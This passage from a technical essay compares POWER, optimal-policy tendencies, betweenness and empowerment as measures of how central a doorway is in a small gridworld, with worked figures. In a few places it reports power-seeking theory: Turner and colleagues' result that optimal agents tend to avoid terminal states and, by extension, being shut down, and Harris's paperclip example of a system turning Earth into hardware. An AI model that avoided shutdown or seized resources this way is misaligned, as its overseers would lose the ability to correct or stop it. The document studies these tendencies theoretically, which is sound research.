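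The long-run share of time the agent spends in each state matters instead. The paper calls these shares a recurrent state distribution. A robot that settles at R3 spends all its time there in the long run, and one that alternates between R3 and R4 spends half its time in each.

The theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can bring about from its starting state. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and no non-dominated pattern outside the two sets shares a state with any pattern inside them. Then for most goal distributions, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the set that contains the copy.

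Suppose the robot starts at L2. It can settle in any of four positions in the left room or any of five at or beyond the doorway. Swapping L1 with R1, L2 with R2 and so on maps the left room onto the right, so the theorem applies. For any reward function, at least as many of its permutations make it optimal to settle at or beyond the doorway as in the left room. If only one position is rewarded, five of the nine possible placements of the reward are at or beyond the doorway and four are in the left room.

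Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to single states. If an agent can stay for good in a given state and could also stay for good somewhere else, then for most goal distributions an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in that state. The doorway, D, is one such state. When only one position is rewarded, the robot ends up somewhere other than D for eight of the nine goals. The same is true of every other position, so the corollary doesn't single out the doorway.

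Neither result covers the route an agent takes. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle at that spot, but the corollary does not imply that they avoid crossing it. The results leave the route open because, when γ is 1, going from L2 straight to L3 earns the same long-run average as going through L4, so both routes are optimal.

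Terminal states are an exception because the agent can never leave them, so a tendency not to end up in one is also a tendency not to enter it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, with the "game over" screen as a terminal state. In the position they show, Pac-Man dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going another way. Going left is therefore not average-optimal for most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's own score. They draw the same conclusion about an agent that people can shut down. So the paper's best-known conclusion is about a state that agents tend to avoid, and it doesn't identify any waypoint that they tend to visit.

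The theorem does support a conclusion about a doorway when combined with the map. The robot can't get from L2 to the right room without passing through D. If at least as many reward functions favour settling at or beyond D as favour staying in the left room, then at least as many take the robot to D as keep it in the left room. Turner and colleagues don't draw this inference. It requires at least as many positions to settle in at or beyond the doorway as on the robot's side, so it would fail if the left room had six positions. It also requires that D is the only way through. With a second door, the robot would still tend to settle outside the left room, but it wouldn't have to use either door in particular.

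Turner and colleagues also prove a lemma about "state bottlenecks", but it doesn't fill the gap. In this lemma, an agent can reach two regions of the map only by going to a certain state and taking one of two actions there. If the futures through the first action contain a copy of the futures through the second, then for most goal distributions the first action is at least as likely as the second to be part of an optimal policy. The bottleneck is an assumption of the lemma, and the conclusion only compares two actions taken there. Whether the agent has reason to go to the bottleneck depends on the goal distribution and on what else the agent can reach.

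Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends these results from optimal policies to a wide range of other decision-making procedures.

### Why a reversible doorway can't stand out

Proposition 5.5 limits how much a doorway's POWER can differ from that of the states next to it. If an agent can move between two states in one step, in both directions, with certainty, then their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards.

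The proof is short. Let s be the state with more POWER and s′ the one with less. An agent at s′ can always begin by moving to s, and from there it can do whatever an agent at s would do. The detour costs one step, during which it gets at least the lowest possible reward, b. This gives

POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ) × b + γ × POWER(s)

so the gap between the two is at most (1 − γ) × (POWER(s) − b). POWER can't exceed the highest possible reward, c, so the gap is at most (1 − γ) × (c − b).

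In the house, rewards range from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, the POWER of D and L1 can differ by at most 0.1, and the actual difference is 0.008. For a more farsighted robot, with γ at 0.99, the limit is 0.01 and the difference is about 0.001. D still ranks first, but its advantage over L1 is almost zero. The limits add up along a path, so D and L2, which are two moves apart, can differ by at most 0.02 with γ at 0.99.

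At γ = 1, all nine positions have the same POWER, because the robot can eventually reach the best position from any of them and stay there. The POWER is 1 when there is a single rewarded position. If each position gets its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the POWER is 0.9, the average value of the largest of nine such draws.

When γ = 1, no action raises an agent's POWER on average, even if moves are irreversible. Turner and colleagues prove a lower bound on a state's POWER in terms of the POWER of the states that may follow it. At γ = 1, the bound implies that a state's POWER is at least the expected POWER of the next state, for every available action. This holds because the agent can already reach anything it could reach later. Chance may still take the agent to a state with more POWER than expected.

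In the paper, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER. At γ = 1, an agent can only seek POWER by losing less of it than it would with another action. This fits the shutdown example well, because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps POWER it would otherwise lose, but it doesn't fit the idea of a doorway as a place an agent visits to become more powerful. Visiting a doorway can increase POWER only if γ is below 1, so that being closer to many goals has value.

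### When the move with more POWER is optimal less often

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it, as Turner and colleagues show with a small counterexample. In their example, the agent can go north or northeast, and each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4 and the state to the northeast has 2/3, which are the expected values of the largest of three and of two uniform draws. But going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going northeast with probability 2/3.

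North has more POWER than northeast because from there the agent can settle into every long-run pattern available from the northeast, plus one more. But two times in three, the best pattern is one that both moves lead to, and going north is a detour. Going north is worthwhile only when the best pattern is the extra one.

The nine-state world contains a similar case. When γ is 0.5 and the robot is at L1, moving to the doorway D lowers its POWER from 0.694 to 0.667. But that move is optimal for five of the nine goals, while staying is optimal for only one, and no other move from L1 is optimal for more than one.

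Optimality probability and POWER can disagree because optimality probability counts the goals for which a move is best, while POWER averages how well the agent does across all goals. A move can be slightly better for many goals and much worse for a few. Turner and colleagues describe this as a contrast between median and mean. Optimality probability is more relevant to a waypoint because it measures how many different agents would pass through. POWER measures how well placed an agent would be at the doorway if its goal were not yet set.

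### POWER maps of gridworlds

Edouard Harris calculated POWER for every cell of several gridworlds and posted the results on the Alignment Forum. He drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent followed the optimal policy for each draw. In a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. Every cell is within two moves of the centre, while opposite corners are four moves apart. The centre isn't a bottleneck, because an agent can go around it.

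In a maze, the results depend heavily on the discount rate γ, which Harris varied from 0.01 to 0.99. For a very shortsighted agent, all junctions have about the same high POWER, dead ends have the lowest, and corridors are in between. Such an agent considers only rewards it can reach almost immediately, so a cell's POWER depends on how many moves are available there. For a farsighted agent, POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of available moves, one at least ten steps from the bottom right cell and the other, more central, at most seven steps from any cell. They have about the same POWER when γ is low, but the central junction has more when γ is high. The same shift occurs in a larger, irregular grid of 220 cells.

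The maze shows the same pattern as the nine-state world on a larger scale. At low γ, a state's POWER depends on how many moves are available from it, and at high γ it depends on how close the state is to all the others. The maze can't show whether being on many routes matters apart from closeness, because the central junctions of a maze tend to be on many routes too.

The maps can also make the concentration look stronger than it is. In his animation of the maze, Harris scales the colours to the highest and lowest POWER within each frame, so tiny differences fill the whole range of colours. Proposition 5.5 implies that neighbouring cells differ in POWER by at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1. Every cell is within seven steps of the central junction, so its POWER can be at most 0.07 lower than the junction's.

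Harris suggests that this concentration may point to competition, because several farsighted agents might want the same few cells, though he adds that experiments with one agent can't settle the question. The small differences weaken this suggestion, at least for mazes with reversible moves, because an agent that loses the central cell to a rival but can stand next to it loses very little POWER as this measure defines it.

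In the comments under the post, Harris links POWER to waypoints. He imagines a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips. It would first turn the Earth into computing hardware, a state with high POWER because it is a common "way station" for systems that make paperclips, thumbtacks or safety pins. He adds that "this is what high POWER means". He predicts that an agent's POWER would rise as it moves towards junctions and fall as it moves on to its own goal. He proposes an experiment to check this but doesn't report running it.

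In the nine-state world, as the robot moves from L2 through L1, the doorway D and R1 to R3 with γ = 0.9, its POWER rises from 0.877 to 0.926 to 0.933, then falls back to 0.926 and 0.877, as Harris predicts. With γ = 0.5, it rises from 0.569 to 0.694, dips to 0.667 at the doorway, returns to 0.694 and ends at 0.569. With γ = 1, it is the same at every state on the route. Every trip between the rooms passes through the doorway whatever the value of γ, so having high POWER can't be the same as being a common way station.

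An agent that has fully pursued its goal can still have POWER, although Harris also expects it to end up with none. In the house, a robot that has reached R3 still has a POWER of 0.877 at a γ of 0.9, because it can leave again. Even an inescapable terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 in Turner and colleagues' calculation when rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, because the agent still collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2.

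## Empowerment and why doorways sometimes score high on it

Unlike POWER, empowerment needs no rewards, because it depends only on how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) motivate the idea by noting that people try to accumulate money, stay healthy or become the leader of a gang, all of which give them more control over their surroundings. These goals resemble Bostrom's instrumental goals, but Salge and colleagues explain them by their benefit to survival, while Bostrom explains his by their usefulness for a wide range of final goals.

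### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose

Information theory offers a way to measure control. It treats the agent's actions as a message and the state some steps later as the signal that arrives. The mutual information between the two is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the later state, or an observer's uncertainty about it in bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the agent's actions. The difference, called mutual information, is how much the observer learns about the state from the actions. It depends on how the agent chooses, and it is zero if the agent always does the same thing. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce, which engineers call the channel capacity. For n-step empowerment, the agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance, and S is the state after the last of them.

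In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. Entropy is highest when all possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one action sequence for each state it can reach in n steps and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Its n-step empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it could be in after n steps.

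In the nine-state world, the robot at D can be in three positions after one step, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The table shows the bits, with the number of positions in brackets:

| Steps | D | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 (3) | 2.32 (5) | 2.00 (4) |
| 2 | 3.17 (9) | 2.58 (6) | 2.32 (5) |
| 3 | 3.17 (9) | 3.17 (9) | 2.58 (6) |
| 4 or more | 3.17 (9) | 3.17 (9) | 3.17 (9) |

The doorway has the lowest empowerment at one step and the highest at two. At three steps it ties with L1 and R1. At four or more steps, all positions tie because the robot can reach any position from any other. A robot that sought the most empowered position would settle at L1 or R1 with a one-step horizon and at the doorway with a two-step horizon. With a four-step horizon, it would have no reason to move.

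Such a robot would stay at the doorway without going through it. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does any of it.

The scores also depend on which outcomes count as different. Salge and colleagues define empowerment over what the agent's sensors can register. If the robot could sense only whether it was in the left room, the doorway or the right room, its one-step empowerment would be 1.58 bits at D, 1 bit at L1 and zero at L2. The doorway would then be the best position even at one step. Random variation that the robot can't control doesn't increase its empowerment. If a draught blew the robot out of the doorway into one room or the other at random, whatever it did, its one-step empowerment there would be zero.

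### The claim that empowered states are central

Researchers suspected early on that empowerment identifies central states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, who linked empowerment to preferred states in 2008, and to Jung, Polani and Stone, who wrote in 2011 that it might identify "gateway" states. According to Ji and colleagues, Jung and his co-authors didn't test this suggestion, and earlier work found that empowerment correlated with closeness in simple experiments, but nobody had proved a connection.

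To prove a connection, Ji and colleagues change the original definition in two ways. First, the agent picks a skill, which is a policy that can react to where the agent is, instead of fixing its actions in advance. Second, the number of steps varies. Before each step the agent continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ, so the discount rate γ sets the horizon. Potential empowerment is the most information that the choice of skill could convey about the state where the agent stops.

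They distinguish this potential empowerment from effective empowerment, the information that one particular set of skills actually conveys. They illustrate the difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there. One that maximises effective empowerment learns a set of skills that take it down the hill by different routes. Most algorithms that learn skills from information measures maximise the effective kind. In the house, such an algorithm would give a robot at L2 skills for reaching as many different positions as possible, and the doorway would be only one of nine.

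Potential empowerment in the nine-state world, in bits, depends on γ as follows:

| γ | D | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 2.72 | 2.70 | 2.57 |

Of the three positions, the doorway ranks last for a very shortsighted robot, second at a discount rate of 0.5, and first by a narrow margin at 0.95. POWER puts the positions in the same order at each of these discount rates.

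The match is no accident. With γ at 0.95, the robot's best set of skills is to go to each of the nine positions and stay there, and potential empowerment reduces to

log₂ Σ rᵈ

The sum runs over all nine positions, and d is the number of moves to each one. The number r is 2^(−h/γ), or about 0.81 here, where h is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. The robot's current position counts in full, and other positions count less the further away they are. POWER weights positions by distance in the same way when a single position has the reward, so this kind of empowerment ranks positions exactly as POWER would with r as the discount rate. The doorway comes first only if r is above 2/3, which requires a γ above about 0.88. Ji and colleagues don't give this formula, and it assumes that moves always succeed and that the robot can stay anywhere.

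Their own main result, Theorem 4.1, also covers random moves and expresses potential empowerment as a radius. Each policy the agent could follow from its starting state gives a probability distribution over where it will stop. Ji and colleagues measure how far one distribution is from another with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits it takes to record outcomes from the first distribution using a code designed for the second. The radius is the greatest distance of any achievable distribution from a reference distribution, which is chosen to make that greatest distance as small as possible. This radius equals the potential empowerment of the starting state. From D with γ at 0.95, the radius is 2.72 bits, and each of the nine skills is exactly that far from the reference.

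Ji and colleagues conclude that empowered states are central, in the sense that a highly empowered agent has a wide spread of possible futures. Their theorem doesn't show that the agent is in the middle of the map or on many routes, and in one of their grids a state's empowerment depends on whether the agent is carrying a key.

### What the hitting-time lemma proves about bottlenecks

A second result, Lemma 4.2, is titled "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states". A rollout is a single run of a skill from the starting state until the agent stops. Suppose the robot has two skills, one that ends at L3 in 80% of rollouts and one that never does. If it picks a skill at random for each rollout, it needs 2.5 rollouts on average before one ends at L3. If it always uses the first skill, it needs 1.25. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. By the lemma, potential empowerment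 is the average of this logarithm over the skills and the states where they end, for the best possible set of skills.

The proof uses only the fact that an event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the identity holds for every state on every map, whether it is a bottleneck or a dead end. In the nine-state world, it holds at the doorway when γ is 0.1, even though the doorway then has the lowest empowerment in the house. The savings are counted in complete rollouts from the same starting state, not in the steps an agent would save by being near a door.

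Ji and colleagues prove a companion result for an agent that picks a new skill wherever the last one stopped. For this agent, empowerment equals the average reduction in "temporal distance", a measure of the time between states that also makes sense in continuous space. This identity also holds for every state.

The evidence about bottlenecks comes from experiments by Ji and colleagues, who estimated the potential empowerment of every cell in an eight-by-eight grid, first without inner walls and then with a wall that had one narrow opening, either central or in a corner. For each starting cell, they drew 500 random reward vectors, computed the best policy for each, and searched for the most informative mix of these policies. This gives a lower bound on the true value because the search can miss useful policies.

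In the open grid, the centre scored highest. With walls and γ at 0.95, the highest scores moved to the door, wherever it was. With γ at 0.5, a central door still scored high, but when the door was in the corner, the highest-scoring cells were in the middle of each side. The corner door is the more informative test because a central door is close to everything. It shows that a farsighted agent's empowerment can peak at a bottleneck away from the middle of the grid. But the door is still the cell from which both sides are easiest to reach, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being a bottleneck from the effect of being close to many states.

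Ji and colleagues argue that the peak occurs because an agent at a door must commit to one direction to reach the regions beyond quickly. This is plausible for these grids, but neither the lemma nor the experiments show how large the regions or how farsighted the agent must be for the door to rank first.

### From control to reward

In a separate introduction to empowerment, Salge, Glackin and Polani proposed the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. As Ji and colleagues quote it, the hypothesis is that empowerment supplies a motivation that is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". This is close to Bostrom's claim about instrumental values, but with one quantity instead of his five values.

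Theorem 4.3 gives partial support for the hypothesis in worlds with a finite number of states. Each state gets a random reward from a normal distribution with mean zero, and in the simplest case the variance equals the number of states. The agent sees the rewards and picks the best of its skills. Let J be the expected reward at the stopping state under that skill, averaged over the random rewards. Then

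J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

I is the information the skills convey, in nats. One bit is 0.69 nats, so J is at least about half the empowerment in nats.

The proof compares any one skill with the average over all the skills:

1. The best skill for a given reward function does at least as well as the better of the two.
2. Because the rewards average zero, the expected value of the better one is half the average gap between them.
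3. The size of that gap depends on how far the skill's distribution over stopping states is from the average distribution, and the information is at most c times this distance.

The bound can be loose. In the nine-state world with γ close to 1, every position has an empowerment of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, so the theorem guarantees an average of about 1.1. The actual average is about 4.5, the expected value of the largest of nine such random rewards. In their tests, Ji and colleagues also found that the bound loosens as the number of possible skills grows and tightens as the agent's control over outcomes increases.

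J is nearly the same quantity as POWER. If the skills include the best policy for every reward function, POWER equals J/γ, because the rewards average zero, so subtracting the current state's reward makes no difference on average. If some of the best policies are missing, POWER is higher than J/γ. So for this distribution of rewards, empowerment gives a lower bound on POWER. Ji and colleagues don't make this comparison. Turner and colleagues define POWER for bounded rewards, and normally distributed rewards are unbounded, but the averages still exist.

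A higher lower bound on return doesn't guarantee a higher return. Ji and colleagues give an example with two starting states. From the first, each of two skills always leads to a different final state, so empowerment is 1 bit. From the second, the agent has three skills and three final states. Each skill reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two states with probability 7/60, so empowerment is 0.57 bits. Yet the return J is about 0.95 from the second state and 0.80 from the first.

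That reversal depends on how the theorem scales the rewards, which gives them a variance of 3 in the three-state example and 2 in the two-state one. With a variance of 1 in both, the first start would also have the higher return, 0.56 against 0.55. But the start with lower empowerment can have the higher return even with equal variances. If each of the three skills reached its target with probability 0.8, the second start would have a return of 0.59 against the first's 0.56, while its empowerment would still be only 0.66 bits.

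In continuous space, empowerment can be unrelated to the return an agent can get. An agent might be able to place itself precisely at any of a million points within a millimetre of each other. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment grows without limit as the number of such points increases, while any reward that varies smoothly over space is almost the same at all of them.

The other failure is that empowerment, unlike weighted betweenness and POWER, has no term for the distribution of goals. If rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills can't affect, J is zero no matter how high the agent's empowerment is. Theorem 4.3 rules this out by assuming that every state is equally likely to be rewarding. The doorway's two-step empowerment would be 3.17 bits even if 99 of the robot's 100 tasks kept it in one room.

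### Objections from the power-seeking literature

Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that POWER is better suited to MDPs than empowerment. They object that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. The choice of horizon can matter a lot. In the nine-state world, the doorway ranks last with one step and first with two. The version used by Ji and colleagues largely removes the problem, because γ sets the horizon and an agent that discounts rewards already has a γ.

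They also show that n-step empowerment can depend on whether n is even or odd, in which case it has no limit as n grows. For example, suppose a junction leads to three dead ends and the agent must move at every step. If it starts at the junction, it will be in one of the dead ends after an odd number of steps, which gives 1.58 bits, and back at the junction after an even number, which gives zero. Potential empowerment uses a random stopping time, which mixes odd and even steps, so here it approaches 0.79 bits as γ approaches 1.

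The remaining objection to empowerment is that it ignores what happens on the way to the final state. Suppose an agent walks down one of two corridors and then settles in one of two rooms. In one building each corridor leads to a different room, and in another each corridor leads to both rooms. Empowerment over one step or two is 1 bit in both buildings. But if there are rewards in the left corridor and the right-hand room, an agent may be able to collect both only in the second building. POWER reflects this difference, but potential empowerment is γ bits in both buildings.

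Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring the information that actions convey about the whole trajectory. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) define a similar measure, "generalized empowerment", as the information that a sequence of actions can convey about a later sequence of states. They developed it for continuous systems with weak controls, and a controller based on their method balanced inverted pendulums without any external reward. If it covers both steps, their definition gives 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second.

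But this remedy removes any advantage the doorway had. When moves are deterministic, generalized empowerment over all n steps is the logarithm of the number of different n-step paths. The robot has 13 two-step paths from D, 17 from L2 and 20 from L1, so the doorway is last with 3.70 bits. It stays last at every longer horizon, because a robot that starts there has fewer choices at its first step and can never make up the difference. The doorway has an advantage only when empowerment is calculated from the places the robot can end up, not the paths it can take to them.

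### Learning options from empowerment

Empowerment can also serve as a training signal for options. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, train an agent to learn options that end in states as different from each other as possible. At the start of an episode, the agent draws an option and follows it until it stops. A separate network then predicts from the starting and final states which option the agent followed. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct option, minus the logarithm of the probability of drawing that option. With 30 equally likely options, a correct prediction made with full confidence earns log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Options that end in the same place earn less because the network can't distinguish them.

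In a grid where random pushes disturbed one move in five, the agent learned 30 options that went to different, localised parts of the grid. Unlike the bottleneck methods, this approach doesn't look for a few well-placed subgoals. Gregor and colleagues argue that a large set of options covering everything the agent can achieve is more useful than a small set suited to a particular task.

These options react to what the agent observes. Gregor and colleagues show why this matters using a narrow corridor that leads into an open square. In each cell of the square, only certain moves are safe, and a wrong one sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes. Moves also sometimes fail, so an agent that commits to a sequence in advance soon loses track of where it is and falls into the trap. By the original definition, empowerment is very small in the square and falls as the sequence gets longer,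 so an agent maximising it would prefer to stay in the corridor. With options that react to observations, the agent learned to move safely around the square. A narrow passage can therefore score higher than the room beyond it because the measure underestimates how much control the agent would have in the room.

Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *IR-VIC*, use the same training signal to find subgoals. They add a penalty for every bit of information about its chosen option that the agent uses in deciding on its next action:

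empowerment − β × Σₜ I(Ω; Aₜ | Sₜ, S₀)

Here Ω is the option, Aₜ and Sₜ are the action and state at step t, S₀ is the starting state, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes the agent to act the same way under all its options except in the few states where its actions must depend on the option. These states become the subgoals. Modhe and colleagues prove that the information an option gives about the final state is at most the sum of the information it gives about the actions along the way, so if the penalty drove that sum to zero, the final state would no longer depend on the option.

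Suppose the robot at L2 has nine equally likely options, one for settling in each position. It needs 1.45 bits of information about its option on its first move. If it reaches L1, it needs 0.65 bits there to choose between stopping and going on, and if it reaches the doorway, D, it needs 0.72 bits for the same choice. At R1 it needs 2 bits to choose among four equally likely destinations. Weighted by how often the robot reaches each position, these amounts add up to 3.17 bits, the full empowerment. By this measure, the strongest subgoal is R1, the position just past the doorway. The robot has to make a decision at D only because it might have to stop there.

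Modhe and colleagues distinguish bottlenecks, which depend on how the states of an environment connect, from their own subgoals, which depend more on the information available to the agent and what it can act on. They add that bottlenecks are hard to apply when the agent sees only part of its surroundings or doesn't know how its actions affect the environment. But their own method needs some extra information during the first stage of training, when the network that guesses the option sees the agent's exact coordinates.

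They tested the subgoals by training on a layout of two connected rooms, then giving a new agent a bonus for visiting high-information states in layouts it hadn't seen. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. The agent had to get from the first room to a goal in the last. In the hardest test, with six rooms that could be much larger than the training ones, agents with this bonus reached the goal 92.9% of the time. Agents with a bonus based on information about external goals (InfoBot) reached it 90.9% of the time, and those with a plain bonus for rarely visited states 86.8%. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points, so the lead over InfoBot could be chance. In an easier test with five small rooms, the plain bonus did as well as the high-information bonus.

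One comparison agent got a larger bonus for landmarks the researchers had chosen by hand: corners and doorways. It reached the goal 85.9% of the time, no better than an agent with the plain bonus. Modhe and colleagues conclude that useful subgoals are hard to specify by hand. But the agent got the same extra reward for corners, which lead nowhere, so the result can't show how well a bonus for doorways alone would have worked.

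## Five doorways that separate the measures

A list of landmarks leaves out whether a door opens one way or both, leads to a large room or a cupboard, stands alone or next to a second door, or needs a key. Changing these features of the nine-state world one at a time shows which measures each one affects. The figures for the altered houses are original calculations on the map, not results from the papers mentioned alongside them.

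Path share is the fraction of shortest paths between pairs of other positions that pass through D, with ties split evenly. Two-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of positions the robot could be in after two moves. POWER is computed with γ = 1 and each position's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

By Proposition 6.12 of Turner and colleagues, POWER at γ = 1 depends only on which long-run patterns an agent can still bring about. The robot can stay anywhere, so its best pattern is to settle at the best position it can reach. If it can reach k positions, POWER is the average of the largest of k uniform draws. The chance that all k draws fall below x is xᵏ, so this average is 1 minus the integral of xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one reachable position, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with nine.

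| Doorway | Path share of D | Goals from L2 with a best route through D | POWER before and after crossing | Empowerment at D (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens both ways | 16 of 28 | 5 of 9 | 0.90, 0.90 | 3.17 |
| One-way into the right room | 16 of 56 one-way trips | 5 of 9 | 0.90, 0.80 | 3.17 |
| Leads to a single position | 4 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 0.86, 0.86 | 2.58 |
| Second door elsewhere | 8 of 36 | 2 of 10 | 0.91, 0.91 | 3.17 |
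| Needs a key (robot has it) | 16 of 28 | 5 of 9 | 0.90, 0.90 | 3.17 |

The goal counts include D itself as a possible goal.

### A door that opens both ways, and one that doesn't

In the original house, the best route from L2 includes D for five of the nine goals, but crossing D does not change a fully patient robot's POWER, which is 0.9 everywhere.

Now suppose the robot can move from D to R1 but not from R1 to D. It can still move from D to L1. The routes out of the left room are unchanged, so four of the nine goals still require crossing into the right room. But once the robot is there, it has only four places left to settle, and its POWER falls from 0.9 to 0.8. It can reach those four goals only by giving up POWER.

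This door also makes Proposition 6.9 apply to the house, which it didn't while the robot could undo every move. At D, the robot can go back to L1 or on to R1. Swapping the two rooms turns every future that begins with R1 into one that begins with L1, and the robot can't return to D after moving to R1. So for most goal distributions, at any discount rate, moving to L1 gives the robot at least as much POWER as moving to R1.

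The half of the proposition about which move is optimal still doesn't apply, because the robot can wait at D and decide later. When only one position is rewarded, going back is best for four goals, going on for another four, and staying for one.

Turner and colleagues describe a cleaner case, in which two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. If one action's set contains a copy of the other's, that action tends both to be optimal at γ = 1 and to seek POWER. They think such cases are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The one-way doorway fits only partly, because an agent that turns back can still go through later.

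The one-way door also changes the betweenness scores, which now count trips in each direction separately and give no credit for impossible trips. D's score drops from 32 to 16 of 56 trips, since nobody can return through it. L1's score drops only from 30 to 18, because trips from D back into the left room still pass through it. L1 now outscores its neighbours, so Şimşek and Barto's rule of picking local peaks would select L1 as the subgoal instead of the doorway.

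Empowerment at D stays at 3.17 bits, because all nine positions are still within two moves. At R1 it falls from 2.58 bits to 2.00.

### A doorway into a cupboard

In the next example, the right room shrinks to R1 alone, so the house has six positions. D still separates the two sides, so removing it would still cut the robot off from R1. But from L2, only two of the six goals, D itself and R1, have a best route through D.

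Methods that look for bottlenecks now give different answers. With a source in the left room and R1 as the target, Q-Cut would still find the doorway, D. That cut has four positions on one side, two on the other and one arc between them, so its quality is 8, compared with 1.7 for cutting off L4. Betweenness ranks L1 above D, because L1 lies on the shortest paths for six of ten pairs and D for only four.

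D also no longer leads on the measures of reach. L1 and D both have a two-step empowerment of 2.58 bits, and L1 has higher one-step empowerment. When a single rewarded position is drawn at random, L1 has more POWER than D at every γ below 1, because the left room now contains most of the possible goals.

Theorem 6.13 favoured the far side of the original doorway, but it now favours the left room. The robot can settle in four positions there and only two at or beyond the door, so for most goal distributions an optimal robot at γ = 1 is at least as likely to end up in the left room.

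These results assume that every position is equally likely to be the goal. The doorway to a small region can still be important if enough tasks lead there. For example, R1 might be the goal half the time, perhaps because the cupboard holds the tools. If the other five positions shared the remaining half equally, the robot's best route from L2 would go through D 60% of the time.

### A second door

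Adding a second doorway, E, between L2 and R2 in the full-sized house leaves every position reachable from every other. POWER at γ = 1 is therefore still the same everywhere, but it rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, because the agent has one more place to settle. Two-step empowerment at D is still 3.17 bits.

Path share falls from 16 of 28 pairs to 8 of 36. D is still the only shortest way for five of the sixteen trips between the rooms (from L1 to R1, R3 and R4, and from R1 to L3 and L4). E is the only shortest way for another five, and the two doors tie on the remaining six, which gives D a score of 5 + 3 = 8.

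L1, L2, R1, R2 and E also score 8. No position scores higher than all its neighbours, so the rule that picks local peaks would find no subgoal in this house. Q-Cut would still find both doors, because the minimum cut passes through them, though the cut's quality falls from 20 to 12.

For a robot at L2, neither door is now indispensable. D lies on a shortest route to only two of the ten goals, D itself and R1, and the route to R1 through E is just as short. If a fault sealed D in the one-door layout, a robot in the left room would lose five of its nine places to settle, and its POWER would drop from 0.9 to 0.8. In the two-door layout, it would lose only D, and its POWER would drop from 0.91 to 0.90.

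Getting through a door is as useful as before, since the agent still can't reach the four positions in the right room without doing so. The useful condition is being "through the wall", which two different states can satisfy, so a method that scores states one at a time splits the credit between them.

### A key

The last change locks the doorway and puts the key at L4. The robot picks up the key when it arrives there and can't put it down. In the original house, L4 is not on any shortest path between other positions. Now, for a robot at L2 without the key, L4 is on the best route to six of the nine goals: L4 itself, D and every position in the right room.

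If only positions count as outcomes, two-step empowerment at L1 is 2.00 bits without the key and 2.58 bits with it, because the key lets the robot reach D and R1 as well as the four positions of the left room. The two values become equal at five steps, because a robot that starts at L1 without the key then has time to fetch it and reach any position. POWER at γ = 1 is 0.9 with or without the key, for the same reason.

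A robot that discounts the future does gain from the key. With γ at 0.9 and a single rewarded position drawn at random, POWER at L1 is 0.834 without the key and 0.926 with it. With the key, the trip from L1 to the far side of the house takes three moves instead of five.

These figures depend on ignoring the key. If holding the key counts as part of the outcome, a robot that starts at L1 without it could end up in seven situations after two moves (2.81 bits), while one that starts there with it could end up in only six. If each combination of position and key had its own reward, POWER at γ = 1 would also fall when the robot took the key, from 12/13 to 9/10. Taking the key closes off three situations, standing at L1, L2 or L3 without it, because the robot can't put it down.

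A bottleneck search needs the key in its description of the state for a different reason. A map of positions alone doesn't show why the move from L1 to D sometimes works and sometimes fails. A map that includes the key has twelve states. On this map, all 24 trips that start without the key and end with it somewhere other than L4 pass through L4. But 45 trips pass through L1 with the key, which is next to L4, so the local-peak rule would miss L4, where the robot gets the key.

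Ji and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. Their agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a five-by-five grid and can pick up or drop a key at the top. Without the key it can't enter the squares on either side. The agent maximises the discounted sum of potential empowerment along its path, with γ = 0.99. It goes to the key, picks it up and then settles in the centre of the grid.

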